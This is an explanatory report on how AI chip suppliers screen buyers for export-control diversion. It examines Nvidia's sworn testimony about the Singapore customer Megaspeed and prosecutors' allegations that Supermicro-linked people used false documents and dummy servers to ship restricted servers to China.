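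**Contract terms for resellers.** Chips pass through several companies, so suppliers use contracts to extend their rules to resellers. A reseller might have to screen its own buyers, keep records, allow audits and require the same of the next reseller. An audit right, if the supplier sometimes uses it, adds more than a promise to follow the law, which already binds the reseller.

**Refusal of support.** Nvidia told the Financial Times in July 2025 that it provides service and support only for authorised products, and that building data centres from smuggled ones made no sense technically or economically. Losing support is a real problem for a smuggler's customers, because large AI systems break down often and need software updates. This can deter smuggling but not prevent it, since buyers can hire independent engineers and strip some machines for parts. A supplier that knows of the diversion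 is also legally required to refuse support.

Nvidia is also adding Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers confirm where their chips are. It will require the software for "neoclouds" (companies whose main business is renting out AI computing power) based outside the United States. Nvidia also says it is applying the Commerce Department's November 2026 remote-access rules worldwide, which commits it only to obeying the law.

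The steps protect against different kinds of deceit, so a supplier that relies on one or two can have an impressive process and still miss a competent smuggler. List screening and certificates are the easiest to apply to thousands of orders, but they depend mostly on information from the buyer. Ownership research and site visits draw on other sources, but are slower and more expensive. When a supplier says it screens its customers, it would be useful to know how many it has visited.

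### Server makers and foundries

Dell and Supermicro described their policies in April 2024, when Reuters asked them about Chinese purchasing documents that listed their servers with restricted Nvidia chips. Supermicro replied that it followed US requirements and would investigate if it learned that a third party had exported its products without a licence. Dell said it had found no evidence that it had shipped those servers to the buyers named in the documents. It also said it required distributors and resellers to obey export rules and could end its relationship with any that did not.

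Both companies promised to act once they became aware of a problem. The value of that promise depends on how the supplier finds out about problems. A server maker will discover some diversion itself if it checks serial numbers when customers ask for repairs, or visits data centres after delivery. If it relies on journalists or prosecutors to report diversion, it could keep its promise and still learn of very little. Dell's answer about its own shipments also does not rule out that a reseller supplied the machines.

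TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, has been more open about this. It warned investors in its annual report for 2024 that its place in the supply chain inherently limits what it knows about who ends up using the chips it makes, and for what. Companies have a legal incentive to disclose risks to investors and a commercial incentive to reassure politicians and the press, so their annual reports can be more candid than their other public statements.

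AMD, Nvidia's main American rival in AI chips, also sells to server makers. Like Nvidia's assurance, a statement that AMD screens its own customers would not establish who checks the buyers those customers sell to.

### Claims about process, belief and outcome

Suppliers' statements about diversion mostly fall into three kinds, each of which needs different evidence. People often treat them as one general assurance that the company has the problem under control.

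| Kind of claim | Example | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Process | "We screen our customers" | Orders that staff approved without the promised checks |
| Belief | "We did not sell to anyone we believed was diverting" | Messages in which staff said they believed a customer was diverting, followed by further sales |
| Outcome | "There is no diversion" | One proven case |

When a supplier says it has a process for checking buyers, the claim is usually true in some form, because almost every large exporter has one. A great deal of diversion can still occur despite such a process, so a smuggling conviction doesn't refute the claim. Testing it requires taking a sample of orders and seeing what staff checked, what they found and what they did about it. The company holds those records, so Warren's question about an independent evaluation was sensible.

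Claims about outcomes are the easiest to refute and the riskiest to make. Huang's sworn admission is strong evidence against any claim that there is no diversion. In Taipei he made a slightly different claim, that there was "no evidence" of diversion. To refute that, a critic would need evidence that existed in May 2025, and to show that Huang was lying, they would also have to show that he knew about it. Charges that prosecutors brought in 2026 don't settle either point by themselves. Still, most listeners would have taken the remark as an assurance that diversion was not happening, and Huang encouraged that reading by explaining why smuggling would be so difficult.

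Nvidia now relies mainly on a claim about belief. In a carefully worded written statement, Huang said he believes the company sold no restricted chips to customers it thought were diverting them "to China" or would do so. This involves both Huang's belief and the company's. If investigators found that a salesperson had kept selling to a customer despite believing it was diverting chips, Nvidia's record would look very different, but Huang could still truthfully say he had not known.

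The sentence is also narrower than the law, which counts awareness of a high probability of diversion as knowledge. A sales manager who strongly suspected that a buyer was a front company, and decided not to ask, could say with some honesty that he never believed the buyer was diverting chips and still have had knowledge in the legal sense.

The claim is also limited to chips diverted "to China", so it doesn't cover unlicensed sales to Chinese-owned companies in other countries, which are another form of diversion. Huang referred to customers to whom Nvidia "sold" chips, so it is unclear whether he also meant the companies that buy from Nvidia's direct customers.

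The statement may still be true, and Huang may not have chosen the words to mislead. Lawyers prepare testimony of this kind, and a witness under oath should not swear to more than he knows. But its value as evidence depends on how hard Nvidia was looking for diversion. Huang wrote that he "did not see clearly enough, until recently" Nvidia's place in geopolitics, and that he and the company now better understood the methods that China and others might use to obtain restricted technology. If Nvidia did not properly understand those methods before, its belief that customers were not using them is weak evidence that they weren't.

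Few of these claims come with figures. In his written testimony, Huang gave no figures for sales refused, red flags investigated, sites visited or customers dropped. Nvidia did say that Fleet Intelligence covers "over 100,000 datacenter GPUs" (graphics processing units, the type of chip that Nvidia sells for AI). Even at a generous $50,000 each, 100,000 chips would be worth $5 billion, or about 2% of Nvidia's $216 billion revenue in fiscal 2026 alone. The figure also measures how widely customers use the software, not how many chips were somewhere they should not have been.

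Figures on failures would be the most informative. If Nvidia published how many servers its staff expected to find on their visits and how many were missing, outsiders could begin to judge its checks by their results. A high number of missing servers would embarrass the company at first, but it would also show that staff had counted the servers.

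## What did Nvidia check at Megaspeed, and what did investigators find?

Megaspeed is a cloud and data-centre company based in Singapore, and US authorities are investigating whether it helped restricted Nvidia chips reach China. The case is an unusually good test of Nvidia's claims about its checks, because Nvidia reviewed Megaspeed as a customer and sent staff to its premises, and Nvidia's chief executive and top lawyer have both answered questions about Megaspeed under oath. No court has found that Megaspeed diverted anything. On 8 December 2026 prosecutors announced charges against three men accused of conspiring to divert servers to China, partly on Megaspeed's behalf. Megaspeed is not a defendant.

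The U.S. government gave its account on 16 November 2026 in the *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice on Megaspeed*. Jensen Huang gave his on 1 December, in a closed interview with two House committees, the Foreign Affairs Committee and a select committee that examines competition with the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, spoke to the same committees the next day. The committees have released both transcripts, along with summaries. The transcripts are better evidence than the summaries, which were issued on behalf of two Republican chairmen who want tighter export controls.

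### How Megaspeed became a customer

Nvidia took Megaspeed on as a customer in 2023. Lawmakers asked Teter whether Megaspeed's lack of revenue and its ownership structure had caused concern at the time. He answered that it was "fair to say" the review "did not find any red flags", according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia lawyer says Megaspeed raised no 'red flags' during customer review* (2026).

This is surprising, because BIS's guidance lists a customer with little or no business background as a red flag. Nvidia may have had a reasonable explanation. In 2023, many new cloud companies were buying AI chips with investors' or lenders' money before they had any customers, so plenty of honest buyers would have had no revenue. That could have justified clearing the red flag, but according to Teter's evidence, the review never raised one. A reviewer who had raised it would have had to find out who was paying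 for the chips, and Nvidia would have had the answer on file when investigators asked.

The ownership question is harder to judge because the licence requirement for Chinese-owned buyers outside China took effect only in October 2023, and Teter's answer gives only the year of Nvidia's review. If Nvidia reviewed Megaspeed in the spring, an unclear ownership structure had little legal importance then, and it matters more whether anyone checked again in the autumn. By November, ownership could determine whether a sale was lawful. The joint statement does not name Megaspeed's owners or allege that it had a Chinese parent, and Huang told the Senate on 3 December that ownership was not why Nvidia later cut the company off.

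According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), Huang did not know or recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, how much revenue the sales brought in, whether Megaspeed had subsidiaries or what due diligence Nvidia had done. He said he had thought Megaspeed had "good operations". Although the chief executive of a company this size would not normally know such details about one customer, Huang had 27 days to prepare for the interview, and Megaspeed was an obvious subject.

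The Commerce Department asked Nvidia for records of "direct or indirect sales" to Megaspeed, so investigators evidently thought Megaspeed might also have obtained hardware through server makers or resellers. Nvidia's knowledge of those purchases would depend on what those companies told it.

### What the authorities did in 2024 and 2025

The Commerce Department says it opened its investigation in 2024 after its own monitoring picked up suspicious activity. Teter said Nvidia knew in late 2024 that Commerce was carrying out post-shipment checks on Megaspeed, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Tim Teter Transcribed Interview* (2026). He also said a US authority requested records at about the same time but did not say which one, as EconoTimes' *Nvidia Counsel Details 2024 U.S. Records Request on Megaspeed* (2026) reports.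 The joint statement mentions neither the checks nor that request, and gives May 2025 as the date of the department's request to Nvidia.

Huang gave his "no evidence" assurance in Taipei that same month. According to Teter, people at Nvidia had known for months that the government was asking about a particular customer. They may not have told Huang, and an enquiry is not evidence of wrongdoing. Still, his sweeping remark looks careless, because somebody at Nvidia could have told him about the government's questions.

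In June 2025 BIS agents and Singaporean officers carried out an end-use check at Megaspeed and interviewed Alice Huang, whom the joint statement calls the company's chief executive. (She is not related to Jensen Huang.) The statement does not say whether the servers were there, which is the most important thing an end-use check can establish. It says only that the Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. Officials must have thought the case worth pursuing, but their reasons may have come from sales records or interviews rather than anything missing at the site.

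Teter first heard of Alice Huang in the spring or summer of 2025, when Raymond Teh, a senior Nvidia executive, told him about a meeting on the Singapore government's investigation into her. According to the committee's index, Jensen Huang and Jay Puri, who runs Nvidia's worldwide field operations, took part along with a Megaspeed lawyer. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's earlier summary, *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter's Transcribed Interview* (2026), also lists Teh and Alice Huang as participants. Teter understood that senior colleagues wanted him to "find out what's going on".

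Teter spoke to Alice Huang and a Megaspeed lawyer, and soon afterwards to Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, about what he called a "strange issue". Kessler sent him to the enforcement staff, who replied that it would be "highly unusual" to share information about an ongoing investigation. Teter then told Megaspeed's lawyer about his conversations with BIS.

BIS encourages suppliers with doubts about a customer to contact it, so the calls alone don't warrant criticism. Reporting back to the customer's lawyer is more troubling, because a supplier checking a customer should not also be gathering information for it. The harm depends on what Teter had learned, and he had little to pass on if the enforcement officials really told him nothing. YAC News' *U.S. officials restricted Nvidia chip-smuggling inquiry after lawyer's call* (2026) reports that Commerce investigators were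 later under orders to clear contact with Nvidia through Kessler, but that allegation concerns the department's conduct more than Nvidia's checks.

### The inspection Nvidia could not finish

Nvidia also sent its own staff to look for the chips, but Teter testified that a team that visited a Megaspeed site in Malaysia in October 2025 could not complete its inspection. He recalled the team reporting that Megaspeed had said the Malaysian government was conducting its own inspection, so Nvidia's staff "couldn't, like, open crates" (Inquisitr, *Nvidia general counsel says he told Jensen Huang 'right away' about Megaspeed*, 2026). *What Nvidia's Top Lawyer Told Congress About China Chip Sales* (Evans, 2026) adds that the Malaysian authorities reportedly wanted the equipment left in place. Teter said that he wanted his staff to see everything, and that when they could not, he decided, "Let's block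 them."

Teter dropped Megaspeed for refusing an inspection, which is the best evidence in the case that Nvidia's checks had some effect. He did not wait for proof of diversion, and he acted even though Megaspeed was not on the government's Entity List. His decision gives other customers a reason to allow inspections.

Megaspeed's explanation could well be true. Investigators can test it by asking the Malaysian government whether it was inspecting the site and whether it told anyone to keep Nvidia out. If it did, Megaspeed was following an official instruction. The crates would still deserve attention, because a cloud company earns nothing from packed servers. There could be an innocent reason for leaving them packed, such as a delay in connecting the power, but packed servers are also the easiest to move. An inspector who cannot open a crate has to trust its label. Prosecutors now allege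 that smugglers in a related case used replica servers to get through US inspections, so inspectors who can look inside may also need to check that the machines are real.

On 1 December, Huang told the House committees that he did not recall knowing why Nvidia had put Megaspeed on its no-sell list. Two days later he told the Senate that Megaspeed had seemed reluctant to let Nvidia look in some of its boxes, which is close to Teter's account. Huang may have asked his colleagues about it in between.

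Nvidia also blocked Speedmatrix, a Megaspeed subsidiary. According to the committee's summary, Nvidia has blocked other companies associated with Alice Huang's network "since November", apparently November 2026. If so, they remained eligible to buy for about a year after Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. People can easily get round a no-sell list of company names by buying through another company they control, so Nvidia should probably have traced those connections in 2025.

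### June or October?

The sworn accounts and the joint statement differ on several points, including the date of the halt.

| Question | Joint statement | Teter | Huang |
|---|---|---|---|
| When did Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-sell list? | June 2025 | October 2025; he could not recall a June block | Could not confirm the date |
| When did Huang learn of it? | Not covered | "Right away" | "Quite a bit later" |
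| Does Nvidia know where Megaspeed's chips are? | Not covered | It has not physically verified every one | Nvidia believes it does |
| Did Megaspeed divert chips? | Under criminal investigation | He did not know of any diversion | Not to the best of his knowledge |

Most reports date the halt to June, following the joint statement. Teter testified that Nvidia had not given the government that date and that, as far as he knew, neither department had consulted the company before publishing it. He suggested that officials may have "read it in the reporting".

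Nvidia may have acted in two separate steps. Companies sometimes hold a customer's orders informally and impose a formal block later, or block a parent company first and its subsidiaries afterwards. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Executives Give Conflicting Accounts of Megaspeed Sales Halt* (2026) says the record does not settle whether the two dates refer to separate actions. Teter said, "I'm only sure that we did it in October," which allows for this possibility.

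The October block looks well established. Teter gave the order, remembered the reason and testified under oath. His testimony did not help his employer, since an earlier halt would have made Nvidia look more alert. His failure to remember anything happening in June is weaker evidence that nothing did. The departments may have had Nvidia documents that he had forgotten or never seen. But they cited no document for the date, and they issued their statement to answer criticism of the investigation, when an early halt to sales made their work look effective.

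By the end of June 2025, US authorities had asked Nvidia for records about Megaspeed, inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive. If the October date for the block is right, Megaspeed could still buy Nvidia's products for roughly another four months. Selling to a company under investigation is not in itself illegal, but an investigator applying the "high probability" test would want to know what Nvidia did to settle its doubts before each shipment in that period. If Nvidia shipped nothing, the difference between June and October is mostly a matter of record-keeping. Huang testified that Megaspeed was a small customer by the time of the block, which suggests that sales had fallen, though not that they had stopped. Nvidia's shipping records would be better evidence of any sales in those months than either man's memory.

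### When did Huang find out?

Teter said he told Huang about the block "right away". "I told him that we should do it, and he accepted it," he testified. Huang had said the day before that he learned of it "quite a bit later".

Either Teter or Jensen Huang must be wrong, though he may be honestly mistaken. Teter's account is more specific, because he describes both a conversation and Huang's reaction. Huang said that Megaspeed had become a small customer and that nobody at Nvidia knew about his personal relationship with Alice Huang, so his staff had no special reason to tell him. That would be persuasive if he had not already discussed the Singapore investigation with Megaspeed's lawyer at the meeting earlier in 2025. Teter also understood that senior executives wanted him to look into it. Anyone who then blocked Megaspeed would have had an obvious reason to tell Jensen Huang, whether or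 not they knew about the relationship.

Teter has his own interests, however. Huang had testified that the general counsel had "ultimate control" of export compliance, and he had repeatedly referred the committees to him. Teter called compliance a "team and companywide effort", although he acknowledged that the compliance department reported to the legal team he ran. A lawyer in that position would want to show that he kept the chief executive informed. Teter also said that Nvidia's global trade compliance team had about 53 members, a useful figure that Huang's written statement to the Senate had left out.

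Messages from October 2025 could settle the matter. Bot Mutiny's *Nvidia Lawyer Says He Told Huang Right Away About Megaspeed Sales Block* (2026) reports that Nvidia's board is investigating. The board should be able to read the company's records, but it may find fewer messages on Huang's side because he routinely deletes them, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026).

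Teter testified that Huang decided in December 2025 to seek licences to sell the H200 to China. If Teter is right about the conversation, Huang knew by then that Nvidia had just cut off a customer because it could not inspect the customer's hardware. The US government would have wanted to know that when it considered letting Nvidia's chips into China, but Teter said that Nvidia did not tell the government about the block.

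Huang's relationship with Alice Huang, one of Megaspeed's leaders, also created a possible conflict of interest, because it gave Nvidia's chief executive a personal reason to favour her while the company was deciding how to treat Megaspeed. He has acknowledged an affair, and he told the committees that he was in "sporadic" contact with her from late 2023 until a few months before the interview. When lawmakers asked Teter whether Huang had wanted him to contact the government as a favour to her, Teter said that one "must consider the possibility". In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of NVIDIA General Counsel* (2026), the two chairmen say there are "real questions" about whether Huang had Nvidia take improper actions on behalf of Megaspeed and Alice Huang.

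Huang denies that he gave her confidential information and says the relationship could not have affected whether his staff told him about the block. Some of the evidence supports him. By Teter's account, Huang accepted the decision to stop selling to Megaspeed without argument, and Alice Huang did not get the job at Nvidia that she asked for in 2026. It remains unclear why Nvidia's executives sent the company's top lawyer to find out about a government investigation of a customer. They may have wanted to protect Nvidia from a bad customer, which would be a legitimate reason, or to help the customer. Teter's calls to BIS are consistent with either motive, but his report to Megaspeed's lawyer is easier to explain if the aim was to help Megaspeed.

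### Were the server makers told?

According to the committee's index, Teter testified that Nvidia does not automatically notify server makers when it adds a company to its no-sell list. The earlier summary says Nvidia may not have told them about the Megaspeed block. Under either description, someone at Nvidia could still have warned a particular server maker.

A server maker that did not know about the block could have checked the government's lists, found nothing and shipped to Megaspeed. It would not have known that Nvidia's staff had recently failed to complete an inspection at one of Megaspeed's sites. That failure should prompt a seller to ask more questions, and Nvidia could easily have told server makers about it.

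Teter confirmed that Nvidia also has some visibility into its server makers' customers. Bot Mutiny reports that he said Nvidia had blocked several prospective deals involving Supermicro after looking into who would buy the servers. So Nvidia can sometimes stop a sale by another company when it recognises the buyer. This due diligence goes further than the law clearly requires of a chip designer.

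Teter accepted that Nvidia cannot legally ship to a server maker if it knows that the server maker will supply a cloud company that is diverting chips. But checking the buyer works only if Nvidia sees the real buyer's name. After the block, someone who wanted chips for Megaspeed could order them through a company that Nvidia had no reason to connect with Megaspeed.

### Fifty Blackwell chips

Blackwell is the generation of Nvidia AI chips that followed the H100 and H200. The committee's summary says Teter "indicated" that in 2025 he might not have treated a failure to confirm the location of up to 50 Blackwell chips as a sign of smuggling. The committee's index, published five days later, cites page 117 of the transcript and says he did not know whether even 50 missing Blackwells would have raised flags at Nvidia.

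Both versions describe how Teter or Nvidia might have reacted to missing chips, so this testimony does not prove that Nvidia had lost track of fifty chips at Megaspeed. "Did not know" is also a milder answer than the one in the summary.

Even so, it is a poor answer from the person who oversaw export compliance. Fifty chips would fill about six standard eight-chip servers, worth perhaps $2.5 million at $50,000 a chip. Six servers may be missing from their recorded location for an ordinary reason, such as a repair or a move between halls, but the owner should be able to explain this within a day and provide serial numbers and delivery papers. A supplier needs to decide before a visit how many missing machines would lead it to ask for those records. Otherwise its staff can find a shortfall and nobody will be obliged to act on it.

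Huang and Teter also differed on how much Nvidia knows about the rest of Megaspeed's chips. Huang told the committees that Nvidia believed it knew the current location of every chip sold or delivered to Megaspeed. Teter said that Nvidia's team had not physically verified every chip, and that he could not rule out diversion on a small scale or at a later date. Both statements can be true, but Teter's shows that Huang's assurance rests partly on inference. Without a physical count, staff would have to rely on samples, paperwork or what the customer told them.

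When lawmakers asked why Nvidia could not track its chips, Teter said that they had no built-in tracking mechanism and were "just like computers or laptops". He argued that nobody at Dell knows where all its laptops are, and that Toyota could not stop Islamic State from using its trucks. He is right that a manufacturer cannot follow every product it sells, but the comparison does not fit Megaspeed well. Export rules don't generally prevent a Singaporean company from buying an ordinary laptop and taking it to Shenzhen. AI servers are also far more expensive than laptops and stay in large data centres that inspectors can visit, as Nvidia's own staff tried to do.

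Teter said nobody had raised a concern about diversion at Megaspeed. That is hard to reconcile with the government checks he had described himself, unless he meant that nobody had brought him a specific allegation. Asked whether he knew of Megaspeed diverting chips to China, he replied, "I don't think I know that even today." This answer is more careful and leaves open what investigators might find.

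### The criminal case

Six days after Teter's interview, federal prosecutors in New York unsealed a superseding indictment, which replaces earlier charges. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) says the defendants conspired to divert restricted technology to China, "Including on Behalf of Megaspeed and its Customers". The new defendant is Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a Chinese executive. Prosecutors had already charged the other two, Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw and Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, in March over sales at Supermicro.

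Each man faces three counts of conspiracy: to violate the export-control statute, to smuggle goods and to defraud the United States, according to Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty. The charges in the new indictment have not been proven.

According to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026), prosecutors say that Shao used companies he owned and operated to hide that server orders were for Megaspeed and customers in China. They value all the servers in the alleged scheme, including those for other customers, at more than $2.5 billion.

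If prosecutors prove this, it will help explain why Nvidia found no diversion when it reviewed Megaspeed and inspected its sites. Nvidia's staff were looking for the chips that their records linked to Megaspeed. The servers in the indictment would have appeared in a server maker's records under another buyer's name, and those that went straight to China would never have reached a Megaspeed site. Huang could be right that Nvidia knows where every chip it sold to Megaspeed is, even if others diverted servers on Megaspeed's behalf, as prosecutors allege.

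It would also make Nvidia's location claim much less reassuring. Counting the chips a customer openly bought can show whether it has passed those chips on, but not whether it is getting more through someone else. To detect that, Nvidia would have needed to investigate who was behind unfamiliar companies placing large orders with its server makers.

Megaspeed's role has not been established. An intermediary can hide a customer's name at the customer's request or for its own reasons, and prosecutors have not charged Megaspeed with requesting this. The joint statement contains a promise to prosecute "any criminal conduct that may have occurred" but no claim that any did. The only account from Megaspeed in the House testimony is the explanation it gave Nvidia's inspectors in Malaysia, relayed by Teter, who had not been in the building.

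## What do prosecutors say happened at Supermicro?

The charges over Megaspeed grew out of an earlier case about Supermicro, a Californian server maker. On 19 March 2026 federal prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed an indictment against three people connected with the company. The prosecutors alleged that a company in Southeast Asia had bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers while posing as the end user, and that the three had conspired to divert restricted machines to China. They call the seller only "the U.S. Manufacturer", but Supermicro, which is not a defendant, has acknowledged that two of the three were its employees and the third was its contractor.

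Prosecutors say two senior people on Supermicro's sales side helped the customer deceive the colleagues who were checking it, whereas Nvidia's staff had to judge Megaspeed from the outside. If prosecutors are right, better information about the buyer would have solved only part of the problem at Supermicro.

The best-known defendant is Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, who co-founded Supermicro in 1993, sat on its board and was its senior vice-president of business development. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a sales manager in the Taiwan office, though prosecutors give his title as general manager. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside contractor whom prosecutors describe as a broker and "fixer".

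Sun has since pleaded guilty. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang has not appeared in court. The Department of Justice's press release on the March indictment, *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, states in a footnote that every fact in the release should be treated as an allegation. That still applies to everything prosecutors say about Liaw and Chang.

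### From purchase order to China

Prosecutors describe the scheme in roughly these steps:

1. Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China. They told executives at the Southeast Asian buyer, which prosecutors call Company-1, to order servers from Supermicro as if for Company-1's own use.
2. The defendants and Company-1's executives prepared false records and messages that presented Company-1 as the end user, so that Supermicro would approve the orders internally.
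3. Supermicro often assembled the servers in the United States. It shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan, and they went from there to Company-1 elsewhere in Southeast Asia.
4. Company-1 used a logistics firm to repack the servers in unmarked boxes and send them to China.

Nobody involved had a licence to send the servers to China. Citing the indictment, Freifeld (2026) reported in *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* that the servers contained Nvidia's H100, H200 and B200 chips, all under export controls. Supermicro's delivery to Company-1 could still have looked lawful, because a sale to a genuine Southeast Asian company may not have needed a licence at the time. Its legality therefore depended largely on whether Company-1 was really going to run the servers.

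Prosecutors say in the press release that Company-1 paid $2.5 billion for servers in 2024 and 2025, and that servers worth about $510 million reached China between late April and mid-May 2025. Press reports tend to treat the $2.5 billion as the value of the diverted goods. Prosecutors may well believe that most of the servers went to China, but the release doesn't give a total for those that did.

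About a fifth of two years' purchases therefore went to China in around three weeks. The timing may have been related to the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide licensing plan, which was due to apply from 15 May 2025. Honest buyers also had reason to order before that date, so a rush of orders from Southeast Asia might have looked less suspicious than usual.

### What did the compliance staff ask for?

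As Company-1 bought more, Supermicro's compliance staff put holds on shipments and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment. Prosecutors say that Liaw and Chang then took steps to get the holds lifted and to undermine the audits.

The false evidence that prosecutors describe suggests what the compliance team wanted to know, including who would use the servers. The defendants allegedly gave the team false documents naming Company-1 as the user, and used encrypted messaging apps to agree on what to tell it. The documents showed only that Company-1 was willing to make that claim in writing.

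A supplier's salespeople are normally a second source of information about a customer, because they deal with the customer every week and may notice if the paperwork is wrong. In this case the salespeople allegedly helped produce the paperwork, so a compliance officer who called Chang to check whether Company-1 was genuine would have been asking someone allegedly involved in the deception.

Another question was whether Company-1 had enough data-centre capacity for so many servers. The defendants allegedly helped to produce false lease agreements suggesting that it did. The question was sensible given the scale of the purchases. If each server cost between $300,000 and $500,000, $2.5 billion would buy roughly 5,000 to 8,300 of them. They would draw about 70 to 80 megawatts before cooling.

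The landlord and the electricity supplier would have known whether a site of that size existed, and neither would have had an obvious reason to lie for Company-1. Unless someone asked them, the lease was another unverified document from the customer.

Chang also allegedly worked with Company-1's executives to manage access during audits and arranged for a "friendly" auditor. "Friendly" could mean that the auditor knew about the scheme or was merely unlikely to look hard, and no auditor is among the people charged so far. The person whose sales were under review should not have had any say in who reviewed them, and an audit arranged that way was poor evidence of what was in the warehouse.

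### The staged inspections

Prosecutors say the real servers had already gone to China before anyone came to count them. To hide this, the defendants and others allegedly set out thousands of "dummy" servers, which were non-working replicas. The Department of Justice published photographs of some of them in a warehouse that Company-1 had rented, and says they were displayed there for an audit by Supermicro in August 2025.

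An auditor who opened the boxes might still have had to switch on some machines to discover that they were replicas. The release doesn't describe what Supermicro's auditor did or reported, so it is unclear how convincing the replicas needed to be.

The warehouse should have raised questions even if every server in it had been real. The servers were generating no revenue, like the unopened crates at Megaspeed's site, even though Company-1 was supposed to have enough data-centre space to run them.

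In December 2025 the Commerce Department did its own inspection. Prosecutors say Sun and another broker prepared for it by reusing some of the dummies from August. The two allegedly changed the labels and serial-number stickers, then repacked the dummies in Supermicro's boxes while surveillance cameras recorded them. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reports that the indictment also accuses Sun of making false statements to a Commerce Department officer during the visit.

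A serial number sticker links a machine to a particular sale only if it is on the right machine. An inspector could have matched every sticker to Supermicro's sales records without seeing any server that Supermicro had sold.

It is unclear whether the staging fooled the Commerce Department. Prosecutors describe it as an "attempt" to pass the inspection, and they brought charges about three months later. Attorney General Todd Blanche said in December 2026 that the investigation had lasted more than a year, according to the U.S. Department of Justice, so it probably began before the visit or at about the same time. The officers may have gone to the warehouse because they already had doubts.

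The government inspection gives Supermicro's compliance staff some defence, because it shows that the defendants expected the same trick to work on federal officers. But if the company's auditor had tested even a few machines in August, Supermicro could have discovered the scheme four months before the Commerce Department's visit. The $510 million worth of servers, however, had already left by August.

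A reported inspection of 2,107 servers is not in the March press release or the summary of the indictment, so there is no good basis for linking it to this case. CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* describes another indictment from the same month that is easy to confuse with this one. In that case, prosecutors accuse two Americans and a Hong Kong national of conspiring to send servers to China through a company in Thailand.

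### Where the case stands

On 8 December 2026 prosecutors added Shao, the executive accused of ordering servers for Megaspeed, to the case. The December indictment contains the same three conspiracy counts that they brought against Liaw, Chang and Sun in March. The export-control count carries a maximum of 20 years in prison, and the other two carry a maximum of five years each. The table shows where the case stood on 8 December.

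| Defendant | Role, according to prosecutors | Latest result |
|---|---|---|
| Liaw | Supermicro co-founder, director and senior vice-president | Pleaded not guilty; awaiting trial |
| Chang | Manager in Supermicro's Taiwan office | Fugitive |
| Sun | Outside broker and "fixer" | Pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026; awaiting sentence |
| Shao | Financed and placed orders for Megaspeed and others | Fugitive |

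Sun pleaded guilty to four counts, three matching the original charges and one concerning obstruction of justice. His plea was part of a deal with prosecutors, and he will be sentenced in September 2027, according to *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026).

Sun's guilty plea is the strongest evidence in the case. Because one of the alleged organisers has admitted to a conspiracy, it is very hard to argue that the whole scheme was a misunderstanding about paperwork. The plea doesn't prove that Liaw or Chang took part. A jury would have to decide that on the evidence against each of them, and if Sun testified, defence lawyers would point out that he had something to gain from helping prosecutors. Nothing public confirms that he is cooperating, though the long wait for his sentence would be consistent with it, since judges often sentence cooperating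 witnesses only after they testify.

Scannell, writing for CNN, reports that Liaw was released on bail after his arrest. His trial was due to begin in November 2026 but has moved to March 2027, according to Patel (2026), in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, a business-news article that is weaker evidence than a court record. Patel says the delay came after Liaw's lawyer disclosed that Supermicro had received a grand jury subpoena (an order to provide documents or testimony), which might produce material relevant to the defence. The subpoena would mean that prosecutors still wanted information from Supermicro, but not that they plan to charge it, because companies often receive subpoenas as witnesses.

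In the December charges, prosecutors also say that Shao financed the purchase of servers for Megaspeed and its customers and coordinated the servers' shipment to China (Oreskovic, 2026, *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*). Jamie McDonald, the US attorney in Manhattan, said that some of those customers had ties to the Chinese military. If Shao did finance the orders, a supplier that had traced the money might have found him or one of his companies, but customer documents and warehouse visits would not have revealed him.

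Company-1 is not necessarily Megaspeed. In March, prosecutors left Company-1 unnamed and described it as the buyer that posed as the end user. In December, they named Megaspeed as one of the parties for whom the defendants allegedly obtained servers.

### Supermicro's response

Supermicro put Liaw and Chang on administrative leave when the charges became public and ended its relationship with Sun, according to Converge Digest. The company said the alleged conduct violated its policies and compliance controls, and that it was cooperating with the government. Liaw then resigned from the board. A week after the arrests, chief executive Charles Liang wrote to stakeholders that the company was "deeply saddened and shocked" and argued that the defendants had deceived it too.

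*How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* reports that the company also promoted Deanna Luna to acting chief compliance officer, and that its independent directors announced an investigation in April into the alleged conduct and the wider trade-compliance programme. Scott Angel, the lead independent director, and Tally Liu, the audit committee chair, are leading the investigation with help from the law firm Munger, Tolles & Olson and the consultancy AlixPartners.

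The investigation is the more important of the two because it can cover decisions that people in the company made before the arrests. It helps that outside firms are involved, since the directors in charge are reviewing a company whose board included Liaw until March. The investigation's value to customers and regulators will depend on how much Supermicro publishes. They would learn far more from a list of the holds on Company-1's shipments, with the name of the person who lifted each one and the reason, than from a finding that the company has strengthened its procedures.

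In August 2026 Supermicro said that its current senior leaders had not known about the scheme, according to Constantin. Liaw was a senior leader while Company-1 was buying the servers, but he had left the board before the company made the statement. Because the statement covers only current leaders, it could be true even if a jury convicts him. It also doesn't address whether the current leaders had seen warnings that they should have followed up.

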